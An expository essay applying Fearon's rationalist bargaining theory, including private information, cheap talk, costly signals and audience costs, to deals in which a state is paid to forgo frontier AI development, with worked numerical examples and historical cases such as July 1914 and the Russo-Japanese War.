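# Private information and incentives to misrepresent: bargaining theory and paid restraint in frontier AI

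## Why deals that would help both sides can fail

Rationalist bargaining theory is a body of work in political science and economics on why parties fail to reach settlements that would leave all of them better off. Its main subject is war, which destroys things that both sides value, so in principle some settlement beforehand would have been better for both. Baliga and Sjostrom introduce the problem by quoting Brito and Intriligator (1985): "both parties would be better off if the expected loser compensated the expected victor". *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) attributes part of the failure to settle to private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and will that the other does not, and each can get better terms by misstating them.

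The same difficulty arises in *paid restraint*, a kind of bargain that writers on AI policy have begun to discuss, in which a state forgoes frontier AI development in return for money, technology, access or security. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The *payer* is the state or group of states that offers the compensation, and the *forgoing state* is the one that gives up development. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write that a provider could share resources such as computing power and data, access to finished AI systems, or financial proceeds, and could tie these benefits to compliance with safety rules.

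### One deal with both values in the open

Suppose a state's restraint is worth $120 billion to a payer, and the state values its own AI programme at $60 billion. A payment of $90 billion would leave each side $30 billion better off than no deal would. Any other payment between $60 billion and $120 billion would also benefit both sides, but unequally.

An *outside option* is what a party does and gets if there is no deal. The state's outside option is to continue its programme, which brings it 60. The payer's is to live with that programme and the consequences it fears, such as a lost lead, a hostile military use, or an accident whose effects cross borders. A *reservation value* is the worst deal a party would accept rather than take its outside option. The state would accept a payment of no less than 60, and the payer would pay no more than 120. The *bargaining range* is the set of deals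 between these two values, which both sides prefer to their outside options.

The joint gain from a deal is 60 units, the width of the range, and the price only determines how the two parties split it. At a price of 61 nearly all of the gain goes to the payer, and at 119 nearly all of it goes to the state. Both parties therefore want a deal, but the payer wants a low price and the state wants a high one, which tempts each to mislead the other.

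If the state valued its programme at 130, no payment would suit both sides, because the programme would be worth more to the state than its absence is worth to the payer. The talks would fail, but neither side would lose anything. The failures that need explaining are those where a range of payments would suit both sides and they still don't agree on one.

### The same deal with one value hidden

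Now suppose the payer does not know that the state values its programme at 60. That valuation is *private information*, which is something relevant to the bargain that one side knows and the other does not. Suppose the payer thinks the figure is equally likely to be 60 or 100. Each possibility is a *type*, one of the possible versions of a party that its opponent might be facing. The types describe the payer's uncertainty, since there is only one real state and it knows its own valuation.

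Assume that the payer can make only one offer and that a party accepts a deal when it is indifferent. If the payer offers 100, both types accept and it gains 20 for certain. If it offers 60, only the type at 60 accepts, so the payer gains 60 with probability one half, an average gain of 30. Any offer in between, such as 80, overpays the type at 60 and is still too low for the type at 100. A payer that cares only about its average gain will therefore offer 60. Half the time the state is the type at 100 and refuses, and the two sides lose a deal with a joint gain of 20, although neither has made a mistake. The low offer has the higher average gain as long as the payer gives the type at 60 a probability above one third.

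If the payer asks a state for its price, a state at 100 would answer 100. A state at 60 would like to give the same answer, because the price goes up by 40 if the payer believes it. This incentive to misrepresent makes it hard for an honest state to be believed.

The calculation also assumes a *common prior*, meaning that both sides start from the same probabilities and differ only through what each has privately learned. In the example, both parties begin by agreeing that a state of this kind is as likely to be at 60 as at 100. The state then looks at its own plans and budgets, which the payer cannot see. Fearon takes the idea from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational parties with the same information about an uncertain event should arrive at the same beliefs. He also cites a consequence that Robert Aumann drew in 1976, that rational parties cannot "agree to disagree"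 when it is common knowledge between them that they are rational and that their estimates differ.

Two teams of analysts may read the same evidence about a state's computer chips, engineers and power supply and disagree about what it could build. Fearon attributes such disagreements to *bounded rationality*, a limited ability to work through a complicated problem, and does not count them as rationalist explanations. In the strict theory, if the payer thinks a programme will fail and its owner thinks it will succeed, at least one of them must know something the other does not.

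### Two things a state can overstate

Suppose a working frontier system would be worth 160 to the state, the state has an even chance of building one, and the money and risk of the attempt amount to a loss of 20 whether or not it succeeds. The state's expected gain from trying is then half of 160, minus 20, which gives its 60.

*Capability* is what a party could achieve if it tried, such as winning in the war models or building a frontier system in the restraint case. In the example, it is the even chance of success. *Resolve* is how much a party is willing to bear to get its way. For paid restraint, it means how much a state values its own AI programme net of cost and risk, so in the example it depends on the 160 and the 20. A mediocre builder that badly wants the technology can have the same reservation value as an excellent builder that has little interest in it.

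A government might overstate its resolve. Its ministers might tell the payer that the country needs its own frontier model to remain independent and that they value the model at 240, while using a figure of 160 in cabinet. If the payer believes the public figure, it calculates the government's reservation value as 100 (half of 240, less 20) and raises its offer to match.

A different government might be candid about how much it wants the technology but overstate its capability. It shows foreign visitors a large data centre where much of the equipment is not yet running, and test results that depend heavily on a foreign model. The visitors leave believing the government has a three in four chance of success. Three quarters of 160, less 20, is again 100.

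Each exaggeration raises the price by 40, but one is harder for the payer to check. It could in principle count chips or test a model, whereas it has much less to inspect when the claim is about what a cabinet would accept. Fearon points out that states also hide their strength when revealing it would make them vulnerable or spoil a plan that depends on surprise. A state that fears theft or sabotage of its AI programme has a similar reason to hide its best work, even while the prospect of payment gives it a reason to boast.

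### What "rationalist" means

In this literature, "rational" has a narrower meaning than "sensible." A rationalist explanation treats each state as a single party with one set of preferences. It assumes that the state weighs the costs and risks of its options and revises its beliefs consistently as evidence comes in. Fearon remarks that the name "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be more accurate but cumbersome.

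If the payer offers 60 and the state refuses, the payer should revise its belief that the two types are equally likely, because it seems that only the type at 100 would refuse. But if the payer would then raise its offer to 100, a state at 60 that foresees this will also refuse the first offer. A rational payer has to allow for that when it interprets the refusal.

Fearon sets aside two other kinds of explanation. In the first, biases lead leaders to neglect the costs of war or misjudge how their actions will bring it about. The equivalent in paid restraint would be a government that overestimates its engineers because it believes its own publicity. In the second, leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. The equivalent would be a minister or a company whose standing rises with the AI programme while the public bears the risk. A government influenced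 by such a minister or company might reject a payment that would benefit the country.

Fearon describes these explanations as important in practice, and even suggests that bounded rationality may account for more disagreements about military strength than private information does. He leaves them out because one can't say how much damage bias or selfish leadership does without first knowing what rational, unified states would have achieved. The argument is reasonable, but it limits what one can infer. A failed negotiation that fits the theory may still have failed because somebody was foolish, and an outsider will often be unable to tell.

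### Developing AI in the place of fighting

Fearon's reasoning about hidden information in war also applies to a treaty in which one state pays another to leave a technology alone. It needs only two parties who could gain from agreeing, a costly alternative to agreement, and facts about that alternative that one side keeps to itself. Fearon notes an exact parallel with lawsuits, where the trial is the costly alternative and each litigant knows more about the strength of its own case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to a buyer and seller who do not know how much the other values the item, and to states uncertain of each other's capabilities and aims. In both settings, a party that asks for better terms runs a higher risk of refusal.

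If talks over paid restraint fail, AI development goes ahead, just as fighting follows failed talks in the war models. How much each side values that outcome determines the terms it will accept.

| | In the war models | In paid restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deal | The two sides fight | The state develops frontier AI and the payer lives with the result |
| Cost of the outside option | Destruction, lives and money | Development spending and the risk of catastrophe |
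| Capability | The chance of winning | The chance of building a frontier system |
| Resolve | How much a side will bear to win the issue | How much the state values its programme, net of cost and risk |
| Settlement | A division of what is in dispute | A payment in return for forgoing development |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to the danger that one state attacks before another reaches superintelligence. The analysis of paid restraint uses the same theory but does not depend on a war breaking out.

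Several recent models of AI agreements have this structure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state deciding whether to join an AI treaty by comparing the value of the agreement with its prospects outside it. Those prospects depend on the state's chance of winning the race, the value of winning, and the probability of disaster. Under plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the risk, even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning may do better by joining. If not, the state that is behind can offer concessions until joining is the leader's better option. The side offering concessions therefore need not be the richer or more advanced one.

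This literature also supports the claim that the outside option is costly. In the game in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause raises both countries' payoffs by lowering the risk of catastrophe and saving development costs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a state can have a selfish reason to stop if it expects to lose more from an uncontrollable superintelligence than it would gain from supremacy. Such a state's reservation value may be zero or less, meaning it would stop without payment, but it has no reason to tell the payer so.

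The analogy with war is imperfect in two ways that affect what the theory can predict. First, a state at war can try to take what it cannot get by agreement, whereas a payer has to buy it. States have bought territory from each other before, or tried to. Fearon lists the Louisiana territory, Alaska, and President McKinley's inquiries in 1898 about buying Cuba from Spain. (Threats of force in the US Senate seem to have made Napoleon keener to sell Louisiana.) Second, war always destroys something, so Fearon can show, under fairly mild assumptions, that a bargaining range between rational states always exists. A purchase has no such guarantee, and in the example the payer's 120 exceeds the state's 60 only by assumption. A payer that is refused cannot be sure whether the state is at 60 and holding out for more or at 130 and will never sell.

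The other gap concerns states that could not have built the technology. If a system is worth 160 and an attempt costs 20, a state whose chance of success is below one in eight loses by trying. It will leave frontier AI alone whether or not anyone pays it, so a payer would get nothing for its money. The state would still accept 60, but it can get that only by passing for a capable state. A weak country that bluffs about its army risks war, whereas this state is no worse off if the payer turns it away. Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states in January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing AI resources and technologies to draw in states that are not at the forefront. Those are the states where a payer would find it hardest to tell restraint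 from inability.

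## Fearon's 1995 argument: hidden strength and the reason to overstate it

For decades before 1995, scholars of war had mentioned private information and the temptation to misstate it, mostly in passing, and Fearon did not claim that either idea was new. He asked what an explanation of war has to explain, and argued that most scholars had left out the essential step.

### Earlier explanations

The historian Geoffrey Blainey came closest to Fearon's argument. In *The Causes of War* (1973), he described war as a dispute over how powerful each side is. He compared diplomats to merchants who trade in boundaries, concessions and spheres of influence. How much a country demands, and how much it will concede, depends on how strong it thinks it is. If two governments both think they are the stronger, each demands more than the other will give and the talks break down. The same overconfidence makes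 fighting look attractive.

Blainey drew his evidence largely from how wars end. The War of the Polish Succession settled little, and another general war followed within five years. That war was also inconclusive, and the Seven Years War began eight years after it ended. By contrast, long periods of peace followed the crushing defeats of 1815 and 1871. Blainey concluded that a clear imbalance of power favours peace, because after a decisive war both sides know which is stronger. That knowledge fades as memories weaken, armies reorganise and new leaders blame the old ones for the defeat.

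Which victories count as decisive is open to dispute. Blainey counts 1918 among the decisive endings, but Lehmann's *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's 2025 edition, calls Germany's defeat in that war indecisive and treats the return of war two decades later as further support for the theory. If a critic can decide afterwards which victories were decisive, the pattern is weaker evidence than it first appears.

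The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita treated war as a calculation of expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. *An Expected Utility Theory of International Conflict* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1980) proposed that expecting to gain is a necessary but not sufficient condition for starting a war. His book *The War Trap* (1981) developed the theory and tested it against the historical record. The results looked impressive, but *War and Expected-Utility Theory* (Wagner, 1984) argued that the theory did not follow from its own assumptions. *The War Trap Revisited* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1985) then changed the model to account for leaders' attitudes to risk.

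Other scholars had studied threats and bluffs before Fearon. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two ways of fooling an opponent. A buyer can lie about facts, such as his income. Even if the seller knows his top price, he can also announce a lower limit and try to bind himself to it. Schelling's best-known idea concerns this second tactic. He recalled it in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* with a line from the book: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Fearon's subject is closer to the lie about income. For signalling between states in general, Fearon refers readers to Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970).

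### The step that was missing

Fearon calls war inefficient after the event (*ex post*) because both sides suffer losses whoever wins. To explain a war between rational states, one has to say what stopped them from agreeing beforehand (*ex ante*) to a settlement that avoided those losses.

Fearon argues that war can be a worthwhile gamble and still be worse than a settlement that offers the same expected gain without the losses from fighting. Wars that leaders on both sides regard as worth the risk therefore need explaining too, although many historians thought that only unwanted wars were puzzling.

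He puts this objection to three familiar arguments. Kenneth Waltz had written that wars occur because nothing prevents them, since no world government exists to punish an attacker. This explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would settle a dispute in such a destructive way. A second argument is that a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. But the rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has reason to offer concessions. Fearon traces these preventive wars to a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

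The argument from expected gains has the same gap. It covers only the choice between war and peace on present terms, and leaves out the settlements a government could negotiate. Even if both sides expect to gain from fighting, they may be able to gain more by dividing the prize.

In two further arguments, war results from miscalculating either the opponent's strength or its willingness to fight. Fearon considers these more promising, because parties that misjudge each other may not know where the bargaining range lies. But the arguments don't explain why the parties don't simply tell each other how strong they are and how willing they are to fight.

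### The splits that beat war

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide in any proportion, such as territory. A's share is x, a number from 0 to 1, and B's share is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, in the same units as the shares. On average, A gets p − cA from fighting and B gets 1 − p − cB.

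A prefers a settlement to war if its share, x, is larger than p − cA. B prefers a settlement if its share, 1 − x, is larger than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently if x is smaller than p + cB. Any value of x between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better than war for both sides.

The width of this bargaining range is cA + cB, so a range exists whenever war is costly. If A grows stronger, p rises and the whole range moves in A's favour, but its width doesn't change. The costs also reflect how much the states care about the prize, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have large cA and cB even if the fighting would do little damage.

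Fearon illustrates this with two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Both expect to profit from a fight, which is all the argument from expected gains requires. Yet any division from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 would leave both better off than fighting would.

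The result needs three assumptions, two of which concern the odds of winning and leaders' attitudes to risk. The first is that there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's fate, so they like a certain half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon suggests Hitler as a possible exception.

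The remaining assumption is that the parties can divide the prize finely enough to reach a point within the range. Fearon accepts that war could be rational if they cannot, but he doubts that this happens often. States can add money to a deal, link one issue to another, or even draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. In the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War, two princes could in principle have taken turns on the Spanish throne, but custom and domestic politics ruled that out, not the nature of the throne itself. Powell (2006) goes further and treats indivisible prizes as commitment problems.

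### When both sides expect to win

Suppose each person in the $100 example is certain of winning, although at least one of them is wrong. Each then expects to gain $80 by fighting. No division of $100 can give both of them $80, so they will fight.

This is *mutual optimism*, in which both sides rate their own prospects so highly that their estimates cannot both be right. Fey and Ramsay, who later examined its logic, define it as war due to inconsistent beliefs. In the model, A puts its own chance of winning at p, B puts its own at r, and p + r is greater than 1.

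The two sides can be somewhat too optimistic and still reach a deal. A wants at least p − cA and B wants at least r − cB, so a deal is possible as long as p + r − 1 is no more than cA + cB. In the $100 example, the two costs add up to 0.4 of the prize. If both people put their chances at 60 per cent, each expects fighting to be worth $40, which leaves $20 to share. At 70 per cent, only an even split is acceptable to both, and above 70 per cent they cannot agree on any split.

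Blainey attributed this optimism mostly to psychological causes, namely national moods, patriotic feeling and leaders who surround themselves with people who agree with them. Fearon points out that this is hardly a rationalist account, although other scholars had often read it as one. Under the common prior, two rational governments can hold different estimates only if each has information the other lacks. Governments do keep military secrets, and they often know better than outsiders what an ally would fight for.

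But private information alone does not explain war. A rational government knows that its opponent has private information too, so it knows that its own estimate of how a war would go is unreliable. If the two sides pooled what they knew, they would reach the same estimate and could see which settlements both would prefer to fighting. An explanation of war therefore also needs a reason why they don't share what they know.

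### How much to demand from an opponent with hidden costs

Blainey argued that states that agree about their relative power are very unlikely to fight. Fearon answers with a model in which two states agree completely about their relative power and may still fight. Both know p, the probability that A would win a war, but only B knows cB, its cost of going to war. A moves first and claims a share x, for example by occupying territory. B can then give way or fight, but it cannot make a counter-offer, so economists call this a take-it-or-leave-it game.

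If A knew cB, it would claim exactly p + cB. B would have no reason to fight, and A would take the whole benefit of avoiding war. When A does not know cB, a larger claim brings it more if B gives way but makes B more likely to fight. The payer in the earlier example faced the same kind of trade-off in choosing between offering 60 and offering 100.

Fearon proves his result for a broad class of probability distributions, but the arithmetic is easiest if A thinks cB is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum C. Let d be the amount by which A's claim exceeds p. B fights if its cost is less than d, so the probability of war is d/C.

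Consider what happens if A claims slightly more.

- With probability (C − d)/C, B gives way and A keeps the increase.
- For each unit of increase, there is also a probability of 1/C that A pushes B into fighting when it would otherwise have given way. A then gets p − cA instead of p + d, and so loses d + cA.

A should raise its claim until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when C − d = d + cA. Solving for d gives (C − cA)/2. A therefore demands

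x = p + (C − cA)/2,

and the probability of war is

(C − cA)/(2C).

These formulas hold if cA is less than C and the resulting demand is at most 1. If cA is at least C, A demands only p and there is no war.

If the chance of victory is even (p = 0.5), the cost to A is 0.1 and the maximum cost to B is 0.4, then A's best demand is 0.65, which carries a 37.5 per cent risk of war. The table compares this demand with some others.

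| A's demand | Probability that B fights | A's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

A could avoid war by claiming 0.50. Instead, it risks war for an average gain of 0.056, while B loses about 0.122 on average. Fighting destroys the difference. A is not misinformed about the balance of power, and it knows the risk.

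The risk of war depends on A's own cost, cA, relative to the range of costs that B might have, and it rises towards one half as cA falls towards zero. It does not depend on the probability of victory, because a stronger A demands more but the probability that B refuses stays the same. Uncertainty about resolve can therefore cause a war even when the two states agree about their relative strength, so mutual optimism is not necessary for war.

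### Why A cannot just ask

If B can make a statement before A chooses its demand, it might say which interests it considers vital or what it would fight over. Such a statement is *cheap talk* if making it does not itself lower B's payoff and it binds no one. Fearon proves that, under one restriction on A's behavior, cheap talk does not change A's demand or the risk of war.

The proof starts from the fact that A can always secure p. A claim of exactly p never leads to war, because B would gain nothing by resisting even if its cost of war were zero. A would therefore never answer a statement with a demand that is sure to cause war, since war would bring it only p − cA.

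Suppose that one statement led A to demand 0.60 and another led it to demand 0.70. Any B that would accept a demand of 0.70 would prefer 0.60, and could get it by making the first statement instead. Only a B that would fight at 0.70 would then make the second statement, so demanding 0.70 in response would be sure to cause war. A never makes a demand that is sure to cause war, so the two statements must lead to the same demand, and so must any others that B might make.

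This is also the demand A would have made if B had said nothing. After each statement, A chooses the best demand given what it now believes about B. A demand that is best after every statement is also best on average across them, and A's beliefs, averaged the same way, equal its beliefs before B spoke. So A's demand is the one that was best at the start. In the numerical example, it stays at 0.65 and the risk of war stays at 37.5 per cent.

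Fearon proves the proposition only for equilibria in which A does not choose at random between demands. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. He suspected that the proposition holds for all equilibria and had found no counterexample, but he could not prove it. He also notes that talk may matter if the same parties meet often enough to build reputations, or if the bargaining takes another form. Later writers studied those possibilities.

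B is in the same position as the state that the payer asked to name its price. B gains by claiming that it would fight, whether or not it would, so even when the claim is true, B cannot prove it with words alone.

### Signals that are dangerous to send

B's actions may be more convincing than its words. A *costly signal* is an act whose costs would deter a less resolved or less capable party from copying it. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public commitments that would be politically damaging to abandon. He adds that the last does not strictly belong in his theory, which treats each state as a single party, because it depends on a public that can punish its leaders.

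Some of these acts are informative because they make war more likely. Suppose B will gain 10 if A believes B is resolved. B can mobilise its army, but this risks war breaking out before A backs down. War would leave a resolved B 5 worse off than if it had given way, and an unresolved B 40 worse off.

If the risk of war is one in ten, an unresolved B gains 5 on average from mobilising (nine tenths of 10, less one tenth of 40). It will therefore mobilise just as a resolved B would, and A will learn nothing from seeing it. An unresolved B stops gaining from the bluff only when the risk reaches one in five. At that risk a resolved B still gains 7 on average, so it mobilises and A can believe it. But one time in five, mobilisation leads to a war that neither side wanted.

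Costly signals do not always have this effect. An expensive weapons programme may be convincing simply because of the money spent on it. Fearon claims that signalling will not in general remove the risk of war through miscalculation, and may even increase it.

Sometimes the war itself is the signal. Fearon mentions that some writers think the United States intervened in Korea and Vietnam to deter later challenges. He suggests that small nations, possibly including the Finns and the Chechens, may fight wars they expect to lose so that others will think them hard to subdue. A rising state may also fight to show that it is stronger than others believe, because they would not take its word for it.

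### July 1914

Fearon's main example of hidden resolve is the July 1914 crisis that led to the First World War. German leaders secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia, then had to judge whether Russia would fight for Serbia and whether Britain would join in.

On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threatening language towards Serbia or military measures against it. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because Russia would have said the same if it had been bluffing. Three days earlier Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

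By 26 July the ambassador was reporting that Britain might side with France and Russia. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, worried that the British and French might take German mobilisation for a bluff and bluff in response. He could see that his opponents had the same trouble believing Germany that Germany had believing them.

Bethmann also had reason to hide how strongly Germany was backing Austria. If this became known, Germany would look like the aggressor, which could cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and he pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference to mediate the dispute. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. By then it was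 much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

The episode shows that a state can have reason to conceal its resolve as well as to exaggerate it. States hide their strength to protect their war plans, but Bethmann understated Germany's willingness to fight to keep the support of his domestic allies and to keep Britain neutral. The British therefore could not assume that Germany's public position exaggerated its resolve.

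How much of the war this explains is uncertain. Leaders in 1914 also believed that striking first was a great advantage, and Fearon thinks that because of this belief, a few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war. He acknowledges that German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and that some historians believe Germany wanted the war. Overconfidence may also have contributed. A review of Blainey's book for the Hoover Institution cites Bethmann as saying that many Germans had given in to the temptation to overestimate their country's forces.

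### Japan against Russia in 1904

Fearon's example of hidden capability is the Russo-Japanese War, which Blainey had also mentioned as a case in which diplomats could not agree on terms. Japan and Russia, rivals for influence in Korea and Manchuria, exchanged proposals throughout 1903. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but the Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions. They did not want a war in Asia, which would have drawn resources away from Europe, but they thought Japan was too weak to attack them and would have to settle for less.

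Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war with Japan, and most European observers agreed. When Japan's leaders decided on 4 February 1904 to fight, their chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided the attack began at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances therefore added up to almost 1.5. In the model, a gap that large rules out any settlement both sides would accept, unless the combined costs of war reach about half the value of the prize.

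Japan had good reasons for its higher estimate. It had clear intelligence on Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region. It also knew how much ten years of reform, training and investment had improved its own army, while outsiders had little combat record to judge that army by. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, knew more about its forces than other Europeans did. This supports Fearon's interpretation because it suggests that observers with better information rated Japan more accurately.

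If Japan could have convinced Russia of its strength, it might have got the compromise it wanted without a war. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army. Japan could have supported those claims by explaining how it planned to win, but the plan depended on striking first, so revealing it would have made it less likely to work.

Fearon is cautious about this case. He says that no one had yet worked out the theory of how concealed capabilities lead to war, and calls it plausible that concealment explains some disagreements about relative power. He quotes the historian Ian Nish, who wrote that many Russians had a "derisory" view of the Japanese military, possibly because of Japanese secrecy. If secrecy was the cause, this is a case of private information. But the Russians may simply have felt contempt for an Asian army, which would have led them to the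 same mistake, and the negotiations would have looked much the same.

### Fearon's reservations

Fearon ends his article by answering two criticisms he expected. One is that private information and incentives to misrepresent it are always present in international politics, so they cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a settlement. He agrees, but thinks scholars have to identify the mechanism before they can build specific models to find out what makes it more or less dangerous. In the take-it-or-leave-it game, for example, the risk of war depends on A's cost of fighting and on how uncertain A is about B's.

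Even a complete model of this kind gives only a probability of war. If A demands 0.65, war depends on whether B's cost is below 0.15, which A cannot know and a historian may never discover. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are therefore necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

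The other criticism is that leaders are often irrational, and Fearon accepts this too. He is less confident about hidden capability as an explanation than the Japanese example might suggest, because he thinks bounded rationality may explain more of the disagreements about strength.

The disagreement before 1914 about how long the next great war would last involved no secrets. Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, published a six-volume study in 1897 and 1898 predicting that rapid, accurate gunfire would force armies into trenches and make the war long and murderous. According to Lehmann's account in *The Paradoxes of War*, most military experts expected a short war, and policy makers ignored Bloch. Anyone could read his argument, which appeared in English translation in 1899. Sharing information does not resolve a disagreement of this kind, because the parties already have the same information.

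Fearon also describes what diplomatic records should show if hidden capability were a major cause of war. A rational government that saw its opponent stand firm would suspect that the opponent was stronger than it had thought and lower its own estimate of winning. Fearon wrote that he did not know of "a single clear instance" of this in any international crisis. Leaders very often changed their minds about how willing an opponent was to fight, so the records support his account of hidden resolve more than his account of hidden strength.

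## Signals, talk and negotiating procedures, 1983 to 2012

Fearon's cheap-talk proposition implies that an honest state will struggle to be believed, because a bluffer can use the same words. Political scientists responded by looking for acts that a bluffer would not copy, and for circumstances in which words alone are informative. In the early 1980s, economists had already asked the broader question of whether any negotiating procedure could bring two parties with private information to every deal worth making.

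### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) divides costly signals into two kinds. A government *sinks costs* when it spends money in advance that it cannot recover whatever happens next, as when it mobilises troops. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer a loss only if it fails to carry out a threat or promise. The usual example is a leader who threatens war in public and would lose support at home by backing down. Political scientists call that loss an *audience cost*.

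Suppose a government and a rival both claim an island. There is a 60% chance that the rival cares enough to fight for it. Otherwise the rival will give way, but only if it expects the government to fight. A resolved government values the island at 100 and an unresolved one at 30. War does 40 worth of damage to either type of government and gives it an even chance of winning the island, so war is worth 10 on average to the resolved government and minus 25 to the unresolved one. Giving way is worth zero to either type.

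The government could sink costs by holding a naval exercise that costs 13. If the rival took the exercise as proof of resolve, an unresolved government could copy it, win the island four times in ten and give way the other six. That is worth 12 on average, less than the exercise costs, so an unresolved government doesn't hold one. A resolved government gets the island without a fight four times in ten and goes to war the other six, which is worth 46 on average. Subtracting the cost of the exercise leaves 33, well above the 10 it would get by fighting every time.

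Alternatively, the government could tie its hands with a public threat, losing 30 in support if it backed down. If an unresolved government made this threat and met resistance, it would rather fight, at minus 25, than retreat, at minus 30. It would average minus 3 from making the threat, so it keeps quiet. A resolved government makes the threat and gets the full 46, because it would not back down and so loses no support.

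These numbers reproduce the main results of Fearon's model. Leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal: they never send the signal and then give way when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, but run a higher risk of war. In the example, the extra risk appears if the rival is less determined and would fight only three times in ten. An unresolved government then gains 13.5 on average by making the threat, so it does, and three times in ten it ends up in a war it would never have chosen with its hands free.

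The two kinds are harder to separate in practice. Slantchev, a political scientist who has written on military coercion, argues that military actions sink costs and tie hands at once. Moving an army to the border costs money, and it also makes fighting more attractive compared with going home. Scholars who looked only at the money had dismissed mobilisation as a signal. (A data centre built to impress a payer would have the same double effect, since it also improves the programme's chances.)

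### Whether audiences punish a bluff

Fearon's earlier article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), made audience costs the best-known example of tied hands. It treats a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who cared little about the issue would back down early, so staying in is evidence that a leader cares more. Eventually the audience cost may grow so large that a leader would rather fight than back down. If both leaders reach that point before either has learned enough to give way, they fight. Fearon inferred that democracies should signal more convincingly than most dictatorships, because their voters can punish a leader who is caught bluffing.

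*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used experiments inside opinion surveys to provide the first direct evidence that voters would punish a leader for an empty threat. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out from the start. In another he threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. In both versions the invasion succeeded and America stayed out, so any difference in the president's ratings had to come from the broken threat. About half of the respondents disapproved of the president who made the empty threat and about a third disapproved of the one who stayed out, a gap of roughly 16 percentage points. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens. Tomz found preliminary evidence that people objected because they cared about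 the reputation of the country or its leader.

Later experiments made the finding harder to interpret. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Jack Levy and colleagues reasoned that a public that values consistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. Their respondents did. Chaudoin (2012) tested reactions to a leader who breaks a trade agreement. People who already favoured or opposed free trade reacted weakly, and only those with no opinion on trade policy held the inconsistency against the leader. This suggests that audience costs are weakest on issues where voters have made up their minds.

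The 16-point gap also does not establish that a threat is credible. The leader has to choose between backing down and fighting, and Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not measure how voters would react to the fighting. If voters would punish a war more heavily than a retreat, a leader who cares only about the polls will back down, and an opponent who follows those polls will know it.

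The historical evidence is even less favourable. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for signs of audience costs and found hardly any. They looked most closely at Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the seizure of American hostages in Iran. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs were a secondary influence in a few crises where the public was already hawkish, but in those crises it is difficult to tell anger at a broken threat from anger at a weak policy. They also doubt that authoritarian governments understand democratic threats as the theory requires.

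Their strongest point is that leaders usually warn of "grave consequences" without specifying the time, place or nature of the response. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. A leader who has been vague can later say that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, or that some minor substitute, such as an Olympic boycott, has fulfilled it. Fearon conceded in 1997 that leaders often make ambiguous threats and then back down, which his model does not predict.

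In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and also found little sign that audience costs had mattered in any of them.

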